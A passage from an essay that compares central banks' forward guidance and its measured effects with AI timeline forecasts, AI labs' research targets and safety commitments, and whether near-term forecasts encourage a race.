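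Moessner and colleagues conclude that most theory assumes a commitment that central banks do not make, and that none of the guidance they examined was Odyssean. In April 2009 the Bank of Canada announced that, depending on the outlook for inflation, its rate could be expected to stay at 0.25% until the end of June 2010. Econs' *Odysseus, Oracle, and Central banks* treats this as a commitment, and the bank itself called it a "conditional commitment", but Moessner and colleagues count it as Delphic because of the words "can be expected". The rate stayed at 0.25% until June 2010, but that does not settle the disagreement, since a bank that had only made a good forecast would have done the same. Holding the rate would be evidence of a commitment only if doing so had become inconvenient for the bank.

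### Forecasts, targets and promises about AI

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is even more purely Delphic than a central bank's forecasts. If the milestone arrives in 2030, the group will have been wrong but will not have broken a promise. Campbell and colleagues think Delphic guidance can influence people because the bank may know more than the public about the economy and about its own aims. An outside group does not decide how fast AI companies work and sees less of their unreleased systems than they do, so its influence has to come from its arguments and its record.

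Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is part forecast and part plan. Redwood Research takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, and virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely in most fields. Anthropic decides how many chips to buy and which research to pursue, and it knows what its unreleased models can do, but it cannot ensure that such AI will be possible by a given date. An outsider cannot tell how much of the prediction reflects what Anthropic has seen and how much reflects its intentions. The closest parallel in central banking is the Fed's regular set of projections, in which policymakers show where they think interest rates may go without committing themselves. But Fed officials can vote for the rate changes they expect, which gives them more direct control over the outcome than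 a company has over a research breakthrough.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company's target was to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A reporter at The Information nevertheless called the two dates a "very specific prediction", much as the Wall Street Journal had turned a flexible phrase into a commitment in 2003.

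OpenAI has described its 2028 target in different ways. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the target in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) as an "internal belief" that AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers "may" be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. That is weaker than a "true automated AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. The wording was firmer again by September, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its intern goal and was making "strong progress" towards the 2028 one. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It chose that definition and took the measurements itself. It also reports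 that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher is not Odyssean, because it does not commit OpenAI to anything it will later want to avoid. OpenAI will presumably still want an automated researcher in 2028, so the doubt is about whether it can build one. OpenAI also promises to slow or stop development of systems that it cannot adequately safeguard, so it is aiming for March 2028 on the assumption that it will not have to stop on the way.

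Published conditions for stopping come closest to Odyssean guidance, since a company that has to stop will almost certainly wish it did not. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules introduced in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safeguards. This promise depended on a condition, like the Fed's 6.5% rule, but it bound the company to hold back.

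Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and the company could not say whether they had crossed them. Government action on AI safety had been slow, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and intends to grade its own progress. In Campbell and colleagues' terms, it moved from something like a promise to a statement of intentions.

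Time inconsistency explains much of this. In the example above, the central bank's loss from keeping its promise was fixed at 4. An AI company's loss from pausing rises with the speed of its rivals, so it is greatest when outsiders would most want the company to pause. The problem is worse because Anthropic had to judge for itself whether a model had crossed a line, whereas the Fed's condition depended on an official unemployment rate that anyone could look up. A company that would lose a lot by pausing has a reason to find the evidence unclear.

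Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's old policy could easily give people the impression that it had tied itself to the mast, like Odysseus. He explains that Anthropic could always revise the rules, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. One commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now put no value on any lab's safety commitments. If that view spreads, people will be less likely to believe a lab that makes a sincere promise.

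OpenAI still has a rule of this type. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability must have sufficient safeguards even during development. OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations, though, and AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Bank of England's 2013 guidance also had escape clauses, which would have ended it if inflation or financial stability became a worry. Those clauses addressed harm that the promise itself might cause, whereas OpenAI's clause lets it relax its requirements in response to a competitor's actions.

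OpenAI did act on its rule in 2026. On 7 August, after early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level in hacking, it restricted the model to higher-security systems. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of that fall, so the total hardly changed. Later that month, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These episodes show that a lab will sometimes restrict or delay its own work to meet its own conditions. But the lab can rewrite the conditions while they apply, and restricting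 one model need not slow the company down.

The law now provides some of the missing constraint. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers of the most advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published one to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The companies still write these frameworks themselves, so the effect depends on how much the law lets them change what they have written.

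A government that publishes a plan to win an AI race, such as the Trump administration's *Winning the Race* of July 2025, is promising effort. It controls the subsidies, permits and export rules in the plan, but whether it wins also depends on its rivals. It will probably still want to win when the time comes to spend the money, so other countries have little reason to doubt the promise. The same was true of OpenAI's target. In AI, then, announcements of speed are easy to believe, while promises of restraint run into the problem that central banks have struggled with.

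### Where the comparison breaks down

The Fed sets the interest rate that its officials forecast. If they forecast a rate of 3% next year, they can make the forecast correct by voting for 3%. Nobody can set the date on which AI reaches a milestone. A company does control its own spending and can stop its own work, while an outside forecaster has no control over either.

The Fed also has a mandate to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, so investors can guess what it will do when unemployment rises. Campbell and colleagues found that, from 1996 to 2007, a simple rule predicted where investors expected the Fed's rate to be a year later, typically to within about 0.09 percentage points. Nobody could write such a rule for Anthropic or OpenAI. Their missions and safety frameworks are public, but readers cannot tell from them how long either company would stop for a given safety problem.

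Central bankers find out almost at once how people have understood them. Economists measure the effect of a Fed statement by comparing prices just before and just after its release, in a window as short as 30 minutes, when little else is likely to have changed. In June 2026 the new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, who thinks markets depend too much on guidance, removed it from the Fed's statement and cut the text from 341 words to 132. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh's gamble* that the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.43% to 4.49% that day and fell back the next. No price responds so directly to an AI forecast. A chipmaker's share price may jump after a lab's announcement, but it reflects expected profits rather than expected timelines. The reactions that matter, such as budgets, laws and hiring, take months, and by then many other things have happened.

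Warsh's objection to forward guidance also applies to AI forecasts. He thinks market prices are probably the central bank's most important source of information, and he wants investors to form their own view of the economy. If they only repeat what the Fed has told them, the Fed learns little from prices. AI forecasters who survey company staff run the same risk, since the staff may repeat the forecasters' own predictions.

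When the Fed's 19 policymakers disagree in public, a vote still decides the rate, but no vote settles which of the many AI forecasts is right. Forward guidance also addresses people who don't compete with the central bank. If they hear that rates will stay low, they may borrow more, as the bank wants. When OpenAI announces that it is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, its competitors hear it too and may respond in ways OpenAI did not want.

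Of those who speak publicly about AI, leading developers are most like a central bank when they discuss their own decisions. These include whether to start a training run, how much computing power to give to safety work, and what would make them stop. Developers control these decisions and know more about them than anyone else, and outsiders can at least partly check what they do. OpenAI's plan to keep publishing its progress towards automated research resembles the practice of New Zealand's central bank, which has regularly published interest rate forecasts since 1997 and revises them openly. A government with the legal power to halt training runs would come closer still. It could limit the pace of development and announce in advance when it would tighten or lift the limit, and a company that doubted the announcement would still have to obey the law.

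## What forward guidance achieved and where it failed

Forward guidance from central banks has usually moved bond yields in the intended direction, and a few announcements changed expectations sharply. Its effects on output and inflation have been much smaller than standard theory predicted, and several central banks later regretted publishing a particular date or threshold.

### How economists measure the effect

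Economists measure the effect of a Fed announcement by comparing prices over a window of only 30 or 60 minutes around it, because bond yields change all day for many other reasons. Suppose that at 2:05 pm investors are trading as if the Fed's rate will be 2% in a year. The Fed publishes a statement at 2:15, and by 2:35 they are trading as if the rate will be 1.85%. Economists attribute the fall of 0.15 percentage points in the expected rate to the statement.

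Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson used this method in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2005). They found that surprises in the current rate and changes in the path investors expected rates to follow afterwards together explained more than 90% of the movement in expected rates around Fed announcements. In their data, the largest change in the expected path came on 28 January 2004, when the Fed left its rate alone. It dropped the phrase "a considerable period" from its statement and said only that it could be "patient" about tightening. Investors took this to mean that rates would rise sooner.

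Campbell and colleagues extended the data to June 2007 and found that when a path surprise raised the rate expected a year ahead by one percentage point, five-year government bond yields rose by about 0.7 points and long-term corporate bond yields by about 0.3 points. Surprises in the current rate had no detectable effect on corporate yields, so the Fed's words mattered more than its immediate action for companies borrowing long-term.

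The window captures only surprises. If investors guess a week early that the Fed will promise low rates, prices move that week and the window shows nothing. It also misses the reactions of people who take days to work out what a statement means. Partly for these reasons, Sutherland, in *Forward Guidance and Expectation Formation*, went through 30 years of announcements by eight central banks, recorded whether each change in guidance pointed to higher or lower rates, and compared these changes with monthly surveys of professional forecasters in twelve countries. On average, forecasters moved their one-year interest rate forecasts by 0.05 percentage points in the intended direction. Sutherland calls this surprisingly small, since a change in guidance can imply several rate moves of 0.25 points each. He found evidence that real commitments had a much larger effect, but only four of the eight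 banks had ever made one.

### Two dated statements that changed expectations

On 9 August 2011, the Fed changed its guidance on how long its rate would stay exceptionally low from "for an extended period" to "at least through mid-2013". In response, two-year government bond yields fell by 0.08 percentage points, and five- and ten-year yields by 0.20 points each. In normal times, the Fed would need a surprise rate cut of more than a full point to lower medium- and long-term yields by that much, according to *Measuring the Effect of the Zero Lower Bound* (Swanson and Williams, 2014).

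They also measured how strongly yields reacted to economic news. If investors are sure that the Fed won't change rates for two years, a good jobs report should hardly affect two-year yields. From 2008 to 2010, two-year yields reacted about as much as usual, because investors expected the Fed to raise rates from zero within a few quarters. From late 2011, they reacted much less than usual.

*Making a Statement* (Crump, Eusepi and Moench, 2013) compares two surveys of professional forecasters that happened to fall on either side of the announcement. Before the meeting, 35 of 45 forecasters expected the Fed's rate to be above 0.3% at the end of 2012. Two weeks after it, only 2 of 46 did. A gloomy report on economic growth on 29 July could also have lowered expectations, but most of the fall in forecasts of three-month Treasury bill rates came after the announcement.

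The forecasters did not come to agree about the economy in the same way. Their average growth forecast for 2012 fell a little and their disagreement about growth narrowed modestly, but their disagreement about inflation increased. The Fed sets its own interest rate but not the growth rate, and forecasters seem to have read its statement with that in mind. Crump and colleagues caution that two weeks is long enough for other news, including events abroad, to have affected the forecasts. They also could not observe what forecasters would have expected if the Fed had kept its old wording.

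The Bank of Canada's conditional commitment in April 2009 to hold its rate at 0.25% until the end of June 2010 also worked quickly. *Central Bank Forward Guidance* (Schembri and Globerman, 2024) reviews two earlier studies, which found that investors' expectations of short-term rates fell at once and that government bond yields fell for maturities of up to ten years, with smaller effects on longer bonds. Schembri is a former deputy governor of the bank. The bank backed its commitment by offering commercial banks loans of up to a year at the same 0.25%, which it could not have repriced if it had raised its rate early.

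Inflation then rose slightly faster than the Bank of Canada had projected, and the bank raised its rate to 0.50% on 1 June 2010, a few weeks before the date it had given. Schembri and Globerman judge that the commitment was largely fulfilled. The commitment depended only on the outlook for inflation, and the bank had stated that condition in the same sentence as the date.

### The information effect

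A promise of low rates is supposed to encourage spending, but people could also take it as a sign that the central bank knows something bad about the economy. Economists call this the information effect. It would explain a strange result from Campbell and colleagues. In standard theory, a surprise announcement of higher future rates should lead forecasters to expect more unemployment, but from 1994 to 2007 they expected less. A surprise rise of one percentage point in the expected path of rates lowered their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters by 0.16 to 0.19 points. Campbell and colleagues concluded that forecasters thought the Fed had private information that the economy was strong. Their estimates for the years after the 2007 crisis were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

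Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson reported a similar pattern in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018). Using 30-minute windows around Fed announcements, they found that forecasters raised their growth forecasts after an unexpected tightening. If this is right, the Fed's promises of low rates partly undermine their own effect by making people more pessimistic about growth.

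Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson offered a simpler account in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023). Suppose forecasters submit their numbers on the 1st of the month, a strong jobs report comes out on the 5th, and the Fed tightens more than investors expected on the 15th. In the next survey, forecasters predict faster growth. A researcher who compares the two surveys will attribute the optimism to the Fed, although the jobs report may have caused both the optimism and the tightening. Bauer and Swanson found that public economic news accounted for the puzzling results. They also surveyed the forecasters and examined the stock market's reaction to Fed announcements, and found little sign of an information effect in either.

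Sutherland's evidence agrees with theirs. He collected the economic projections that central banks published alongside their decisions and found that forecasters gave them no weight when predicting interest rates, relying instead on their own forecasts of growth and inflation. The euro-area task force, however, concluded in *Rate forward guidance in an environment of large central bank balance sheets* that although markets had mostly understood the European Central Bank's guidance since 2014 as a commitment, the effects were large and lasting when they took it as news about the economy, and could weaken the guidance. For the Fed, Bauer and Swanson's explanation seems stronger, because it accounts for the same data without assuming the Fed knows more than professional forecasters.

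### Why the effects were smaller than theory predicted

The standard models that central banks use imply that guidance about the distant future should have enormous effects, but it does not. Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle.

The prediction comes from how households in these models decide when to spend. They prefer steady spending and change it only when interest rates reward them for spending earlier or later. Suppose a central bank promises to cut the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) for one quarter five years from now, and that the cut makes households spend 1% more in that quarter than in the one after it. Rates in the earlier quarters are unchanged, so households keep their spending steady across them by spending 1% more in every quarter from now until the cut.

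A promised interest rate cut five years away therefore raises spending today by as much as an immediate cut would, and keeps it up for 21 quarters instead of one. Companies in these models set prices partly on expected future sales. If each quarter of extra spending adds 0.1 percentage points to inflation now, an immediate cut adds 0.1 points and a promised cut in five years adds about 2.1. Promises of later cuts should therefore raise inflation more.

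*The Forward Guidance Puzzle* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson, 2023) used surveys of professional forecasters to measure how expectations responded to forward guidance. Guidance that pointed to lower interest rates raised expected output and inflation, but the effect on output was 28 times smaller than standard models implied, and the effect on inflation 8 times smaller.

Several explanations of the gap may hold at once. *The forward guidance paradox* (Merler, 2017) summarises work by Alisdair McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson, in which households face income risks they cannot insure against and limits on how much they can borrow. The promise of a low interest rate five years from now will not make such households spend heavily today, because they may need their savings or be unable to borrow. Merler also describes a Bank of England study by Alex Haberis and colleagues in which people doubt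 that the bank will keep its word. The longer the bank promises low rates, the more tempted it is to break the promise, so extending it may add nothing.

The task force also found that professional experts paid the most attention to guidance, while limited evidence suggested that households paid very little. Its models matched the data when they allowed for a share of inattentive people. It estimates that guidance that lowers the one-year interest rate expected a year ahead by 0.10 percentage points raises output by about 0.17% at the peak and adds about 0.1 percentage points to inflation in total.

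A related approach estimates how many people take announcements into account at all. *Living Up to Expectations* (Cole, Martinez-Garcia and Sims, 2023) uses a model in which some households include the central bank's announcements in their expectations and the rest extrapolate from past data. It estimates the share of attentive households from three decades of surveys and economic figures.

| Country | Estimated share, 1990–2007 | Estimated share, 2005–2022 |
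|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| United Kingdom | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Germany | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Japan | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The share fell in all four countries during the years when central banks relied most on guidance. By the end, a given piece of American guidance had about two-thirds of its earlier effect on output and inflation. Cole and colleagues call the share a measure of credibility but acknowledge that the label is loose, since a household may ignore an announcement without disbelieving it. The original paper examined how inflation would have behaved if central banks had been perfectly credible, while the revised *Living Up to Expectations* (2026) examines what would have happened if everyone had fully incorporated the banks' announcements. A fall in the share could mean that people trusted central banks less or that fewer people were paying attention to their announcements.

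### Three failures

The Bank of England announced in August 2013 that it would not raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then close to 8%, had fallen below 7%. Its forecasts suggested this would take about three years. Unemployment fell to about 7% within half a year, because employers were hiring quickly while output per worker hardly grew. The bank did not think the economy was ready for higher rates, and in February 2014 it replaced the threshold with a broader assessment of spare capacity. It next raised its rate in November 2017.

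The Bank of England was right that rates would stay low for a long time, but it made the mistake of choosing an indicator that stopped measuring what it cared about. Anyone who took 7% unemployment as the signal for a rate rise would first have expected one in 2016, then within months, but the rise came more than four years after the original announcement. Ben Broadbent, a deputy governor, later criticised the guidance as too convoluted for financial markets.

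Australia's central bank made the opposite mistake and was wrong about the date. In November 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its rate to 0.10% and said it did not expect to raise it for at least three years. From February 2021 it said the conditions for a rise would not be met "until 2024 at the earliest". Inflation first had to be sustainably between 2% and 3%, which would require much faster wage growth. But inflation picked up, and the bank raised the rate to 0.35% in May 2022 and by another half point in June.

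The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* reports that the public remembered "2024" and forgot the conditions, which were complicated and kept changing. Many people thought the bank had broken a promise, and its reputation suffered considerably. Its board had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would make the message less clear and less effective. Financial markets had begun to price in earlier rises by February 2021, so the investors who followed the bank most closely were among the least misled, while borrowers had less warning. The governor, Philip Lowe, apologised in November 2022 to people who had acted on the bank's guidance, and the government did not renew his term. Schembri and Globerman think the delay in raising rates contributed to that decision.

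The date was also hard to withdraw because the bank had tied another policy to it. The bank was holding down the yield on a government bond that matured in April 2024, which made sense only if its own interest rate stayed low until then. Moving the date earlier would have undermined the bond policy, so the bank kept the date until it abandoned that policy in November 2021.

In September 2020 the Fed committed to keeping its interest rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. In early 2021 the median Fed official expected no rate increase until after 2023. Consumer price inflation reached 5% in May and about 7% by December, when the Fed was still saying it would wait for maximum employment. It first raised its rate, by a quarter of a point, in March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1% that June, and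 by July 2023 the Fed had raised its rate to between 5.25% and 5.5%.

The economist Lawrence Summers has argued that the Fed feels bound to follow policies it has promised even after events show they are unwise. Central bankers reply that they were guarding against a much worse slump and that disrupted supply caused most of the inflation. Comparing the Fed with central banks that gave more flexible guidance partly supports both sides.

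| Central bank | Guidance in early 2021 | First rise | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | One-year commitment, which it let lapse in March 2021 | October 2021 | 7.3% |
| Canada | No rise until 2023, brought forward in April to the second half of 2022 | March 2022 | 8.1% |
| United States | No rise until after 2023, according to the median official | March 2022 | 9.1% |
| Australia | No rise until 2024 at the earliest | May 2022 | 7.8% |

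New Zealand, which had made the shortest commitment, raised rates first, and Australia, which had made the longest, raised them last. But inflation peaks did not follow the same order, and Canada still had high inflation after changing the date in its guidance twice in 2021. Guidance probably delayed some of the rate rises, most clearly in Australia, but nobody can say how much of the inflation it caused, because there are only four countries to compare and all faced a global supply shock.

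### When people want to match each other

Australian homeowners relied on the central bank's date because they had little else to go on. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) showed that people who care about what others will do may rely on a public forecast even when they have good information of their own.

In their model, everyone sees the same public signal and a private signal of their own. Each person wants to choose an action close to both the truth and what everyone else chooses, and r measures how much the second aim counts. People give the public signal a weight of α / (α + β(1 − r)), where α is the precision of the public signal and β is the precision of each private one (precision is one divided by the variance of the error).

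If both signals are equally precise, with α = β = 1, and people don't care about matching, the weight on the public signal is 0.5. Now let r be 0.5. Each person knows that everyone else has seen the public signal, so it is a better guide to other people's choices than her private signal. If she expects others to put a weight of 0.5 on it, her best weight is 0.625. But others will reason the same way, which raises her best weight to 0.656. Further rounds of this reasoning bring it to 0.67, the figure the formula gives.

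Suppose that a defined kind of AI will arrive in 2034, that companies' private estimates are scattered around that year, and that a famous public forecast gives 2028. Companies that care only about being right will plan for 2031 on average. If they also want to match each other's plans, with r at 0.5, they will plan for 2030, although their own best estimates still average 2031. The error in the public forecast has more effect because every company knows that the others have seen the forecast too.

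This can make a public forecast worse than no forecast. The table shows the average squared error in people's plans when r = 0.75 and private precision is 1.

| Precision of the public forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No public forecast | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |

Many readers took Morris and Shin to have made a case against openness by central banks. Lars Svensson, who later became a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, replied in 2006 that their model mostly supports openness. In the model, making a public forecast more precise does harm only if the forecast is less than one-eighth as precise as private information, whatever the value of r. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank, with its large research staff, would forecast so much less precisely than an individual. Publishing a forecast that is at least as precise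 as private information is always better than publishing none. In a middle range, which includes the table's second and third rows of figures, improving a poor forecast would help, but not publishing it would be better still.

In *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (2019), Michael Ehrmann, Gaetano Gaballo and colleagues looked for harm from public information in real markets by comparing how bond yields in several countries reacted to economic news under different types of guidance. Guidance generally made yields react less, as in the United States after August 2011. But guidance that gave a date less than about 18 months away made them react more, as if investors had become less certain.

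In their explanation, investors learn from market prices, which combine what many people know. When a central bank publishes a date, investors rely less on their own information when they trade, so prices reflect less of it. If the date is only slightly informative, the information lost from prices can outweigh what the date adds, even if investors have no wish to match one another. If the date is very informative, uncertainty falls.

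### Which lessons apply to AI forecasts

The Fed's success in August 2011 is a poor guide to what AI forecasters can do. Professional forecasters adopted its interest rate path almost unanimously but largely kept their own views on growth and inflation, which the Fed did not control. An outside group that forecasts AI timelines doesn't control them either, so specialists will probably weigh its forecast against their own evidence, as Sutherland's forecasters did with central banks' projections, and adjust their views a little or not at all. A developer's statements about its own training runs might influence them more.

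Australia's experience applies more directly, because it shows how the public reads a date that comes with conditions. The Reserve Bank of Australia repeated its conditions in every announcement, and people still remembered only the year. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and people are likely to forget that condition too. Anyone who wants a warning about AI to be heard is tempted to play down uncertainty for the same reason the bank did.

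Canada's loans have no equivalent in forecasting. An outside forecaster can stake money on a prediction but cannot penalize an AI company for ignoring an early date. A company could copy the Canadian method, for example by signing contracts that would cost it money if it broke its stated plan.

Bauer and Swanson doubt the information effect because professional forecasters see nearly the same statistics as the Fed and so have little to learn from it. AI companies have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test, so rivals could learn something new when one company forecasts an early date. But as Bauer and Swanson warn, a forecast and the apparent reaction to it may both be responses to the same news. Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward in November 2026 in response to METR's estimate. If a company had hurried that month, it might have been reacting to the same estimate rather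 than to their forecast.

The method Crump and colleagues used could help with this, since it needs no market prices. Researchers could question a panel of company staff or officials shortly before and after a prominent forecast comes out, and record what other news arrived in between.

The forward guidance puzzle is a reason not to assume that everyone responds fully. In the worked example, AI arrived 0.4 years sooner for each year that the published date moved forward, but this assumed that everyone adopted the published date. Economists who made similar assumptions about interest rates predicted effects many times too large. The size of their error does not carry over to AI, though. Guidance had weaker effects than they predicted partly because millions of households were inattentive or unable to borrow. A few well-funded companies make most of the decisions about advanced AI, and their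 staff follow the subject closely.

The Bank of England's trouble with its unemployment threshold could easily recur in AI. A government might plan to act when AI systems pass a certain test or can complete tasks of a certain length. Systems could reach that threshold years early without the general ability it was meant to indicate, just as British unemployment fell without the recovery the bank was waiting for. The government would then have to choose between acting too soon and abandoning its rule.

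Svensson's reassurance is weaker for AI than for central banks. A public forecast is one-eighth as precise as private information when its typical error is about 2.8 times as large. That seems unlikely for the Bank of Canada's view of inflation but quite possible for an outsider's forecast of what one company will achieve next year, because the company can judge its own progress far better. The company knows much less about its rivals, so a public forecast of their progress may well improve its planning. But Morris and Shin count only how close people's plans come to the truth, and a company with an accurate idea of when its rivals will reach a milestone may use it to try to get there first.

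## Do near dates feed a race?

A company that expects its rivals to reach a milestone soon has a reason to hurry. If public forecasts create or strengthen that expectation, they may speed up the developments they predict. The argument has four premises:

1. Decision-makers believe the forecast.
2. A nearer date makes delay costlier.
3. Each decision-maker expects its rivals to reason in the same way.
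4. So they speed up or take less care.

No researcher has followed a real AI forecast through all four steps. Most of the evidence covers a single step, and little of it concerns forecasts directly.

### Forecasts that reached Washington

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the United States had to build it before China. He wrote that the free world's "very survival" would be at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions reports that the essays influenced American policy circles. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its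 AI Action Plan and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

The order of events is consistent with an early forecast persuading officials to race, but also with other explanations. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to watch the security effects of trade with China, so its members hardly needed a forecast to see China as a rival. The Action Plan calls for the United States to have the largest AI ecosystem and to set global standards, and a country can compete for both whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

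The clearest case of a forecast reaching a senior official is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025. On 15 May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later he published one with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* when he discussed the arms race with China, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, name Vance as a reader of *AI 2027*. In the interview, Douthat asked whether the United States might pause if AI threatened to escape human control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

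*AI 2027* has an ending in which a rushed race leads to human extinction, so it can hardly have been meant to encourage racing. Vance took the warning seriously enough not to rule out a pause, but he still judged a pause by what China would do. He was already thinking in these terms in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, when he attended an AI summit in Paris. Fortune (2025) reports that he pressed the administration's forceful new diplomacy there. The Free Press quotes him promising to keep the United States the leader in AI and warning against overregulation. The scenario may have made the race feel more urgent to him, but it did not give him the idea of a race.

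The leaders of AI companies needed even less persuading. Before *AI 2027* came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could arrive as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said human-level AI was three to five years away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, so their forecasts partly spread ideas from inside the labs to people outside. That suggests forecasts influence officials and investors more than they influence the labs.

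The AI Futures Project's revised forecast offers a rough test of whether labs respond to public dates. By the end of 2025, the group had moved its date for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. If labs had been setting their pace by the group's forecasts, some might have relaxed their schedules. OpenAI kept its target of an automated researcher by March 2028. But one target is weak evidence, since OpenAI could see its own unreleased models and didn't need an outside forecast.

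Officials' beliefs also vary more than the speeches suggest. Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, told PBS that imminent superintelligence and an all-out race with China was one of several scenarios to plan for, although the heads of major American labs would say it was already happening. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND researchers have advised the government to keep its options open because nobody knows how the technology will develop. Officials who plan this way can take an early date seriously without basing all their plans on it.

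### What bond prices show about belief

Investors' beliefs are easier to measure because investors trade on them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases where the median Metaculus forecast date for a defined form of general AI had moved earlier.

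The falls in interest rates are surprising, because people who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them have less reason to save, which should push rates up. Under a standard model, the falls mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss the possibility that AI may enrich households that save a lot and buy bonds, or may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They say their data cannot settle the question.

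*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the exercise with 47 models, 23 of them open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The paper also found no meaningful difference between releases after which forecasters moved their AGI date earlier and those after which they moved it later. That undermines the evidence that bears most directly on timelines.

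Even if Andrews and Farboodi's pattern holds, they studied product releases, and the forecasters and bond traders may both have been reacting to the products. The effect on racing would also be small. A company that borrows $10 billion to build data centres saves $10 million a year if its interest rate falls by 0.1 points, which is too little to change many plans. The bond evidence supports little more than the view that some investors take large effects from AI seriously.

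### What a delay costs

Take a lab that could release a powerful system today but would like six more months of safety testing. A rival is working on the same kind of system, and the lab thinks the rival is equally likely to finish in any month, provided it has not finished already. (Statisticians call this a constant hazard.) The chance that the rival finishes during the delay is then

1 − 2^(−delay ÷ median time to arrival).

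If the rival's median arrival is five years away, a lab that spends six months on testing has a 1 − 2^(−0.1), or 7%, chance of losing its lead in that time. If the median is one year away, the chance is 1 − 2^(−0.5), or 29%, about four times as high.

Vance made the same point more loosely when he said that in AI "six months is a lifetime", The Blaze reports. But he also said the United States was 12 months, maybe two years, ahead of China in chips, infrastructure and engineering talent. On those figures, the United States would still be ahead after a six-month delay.

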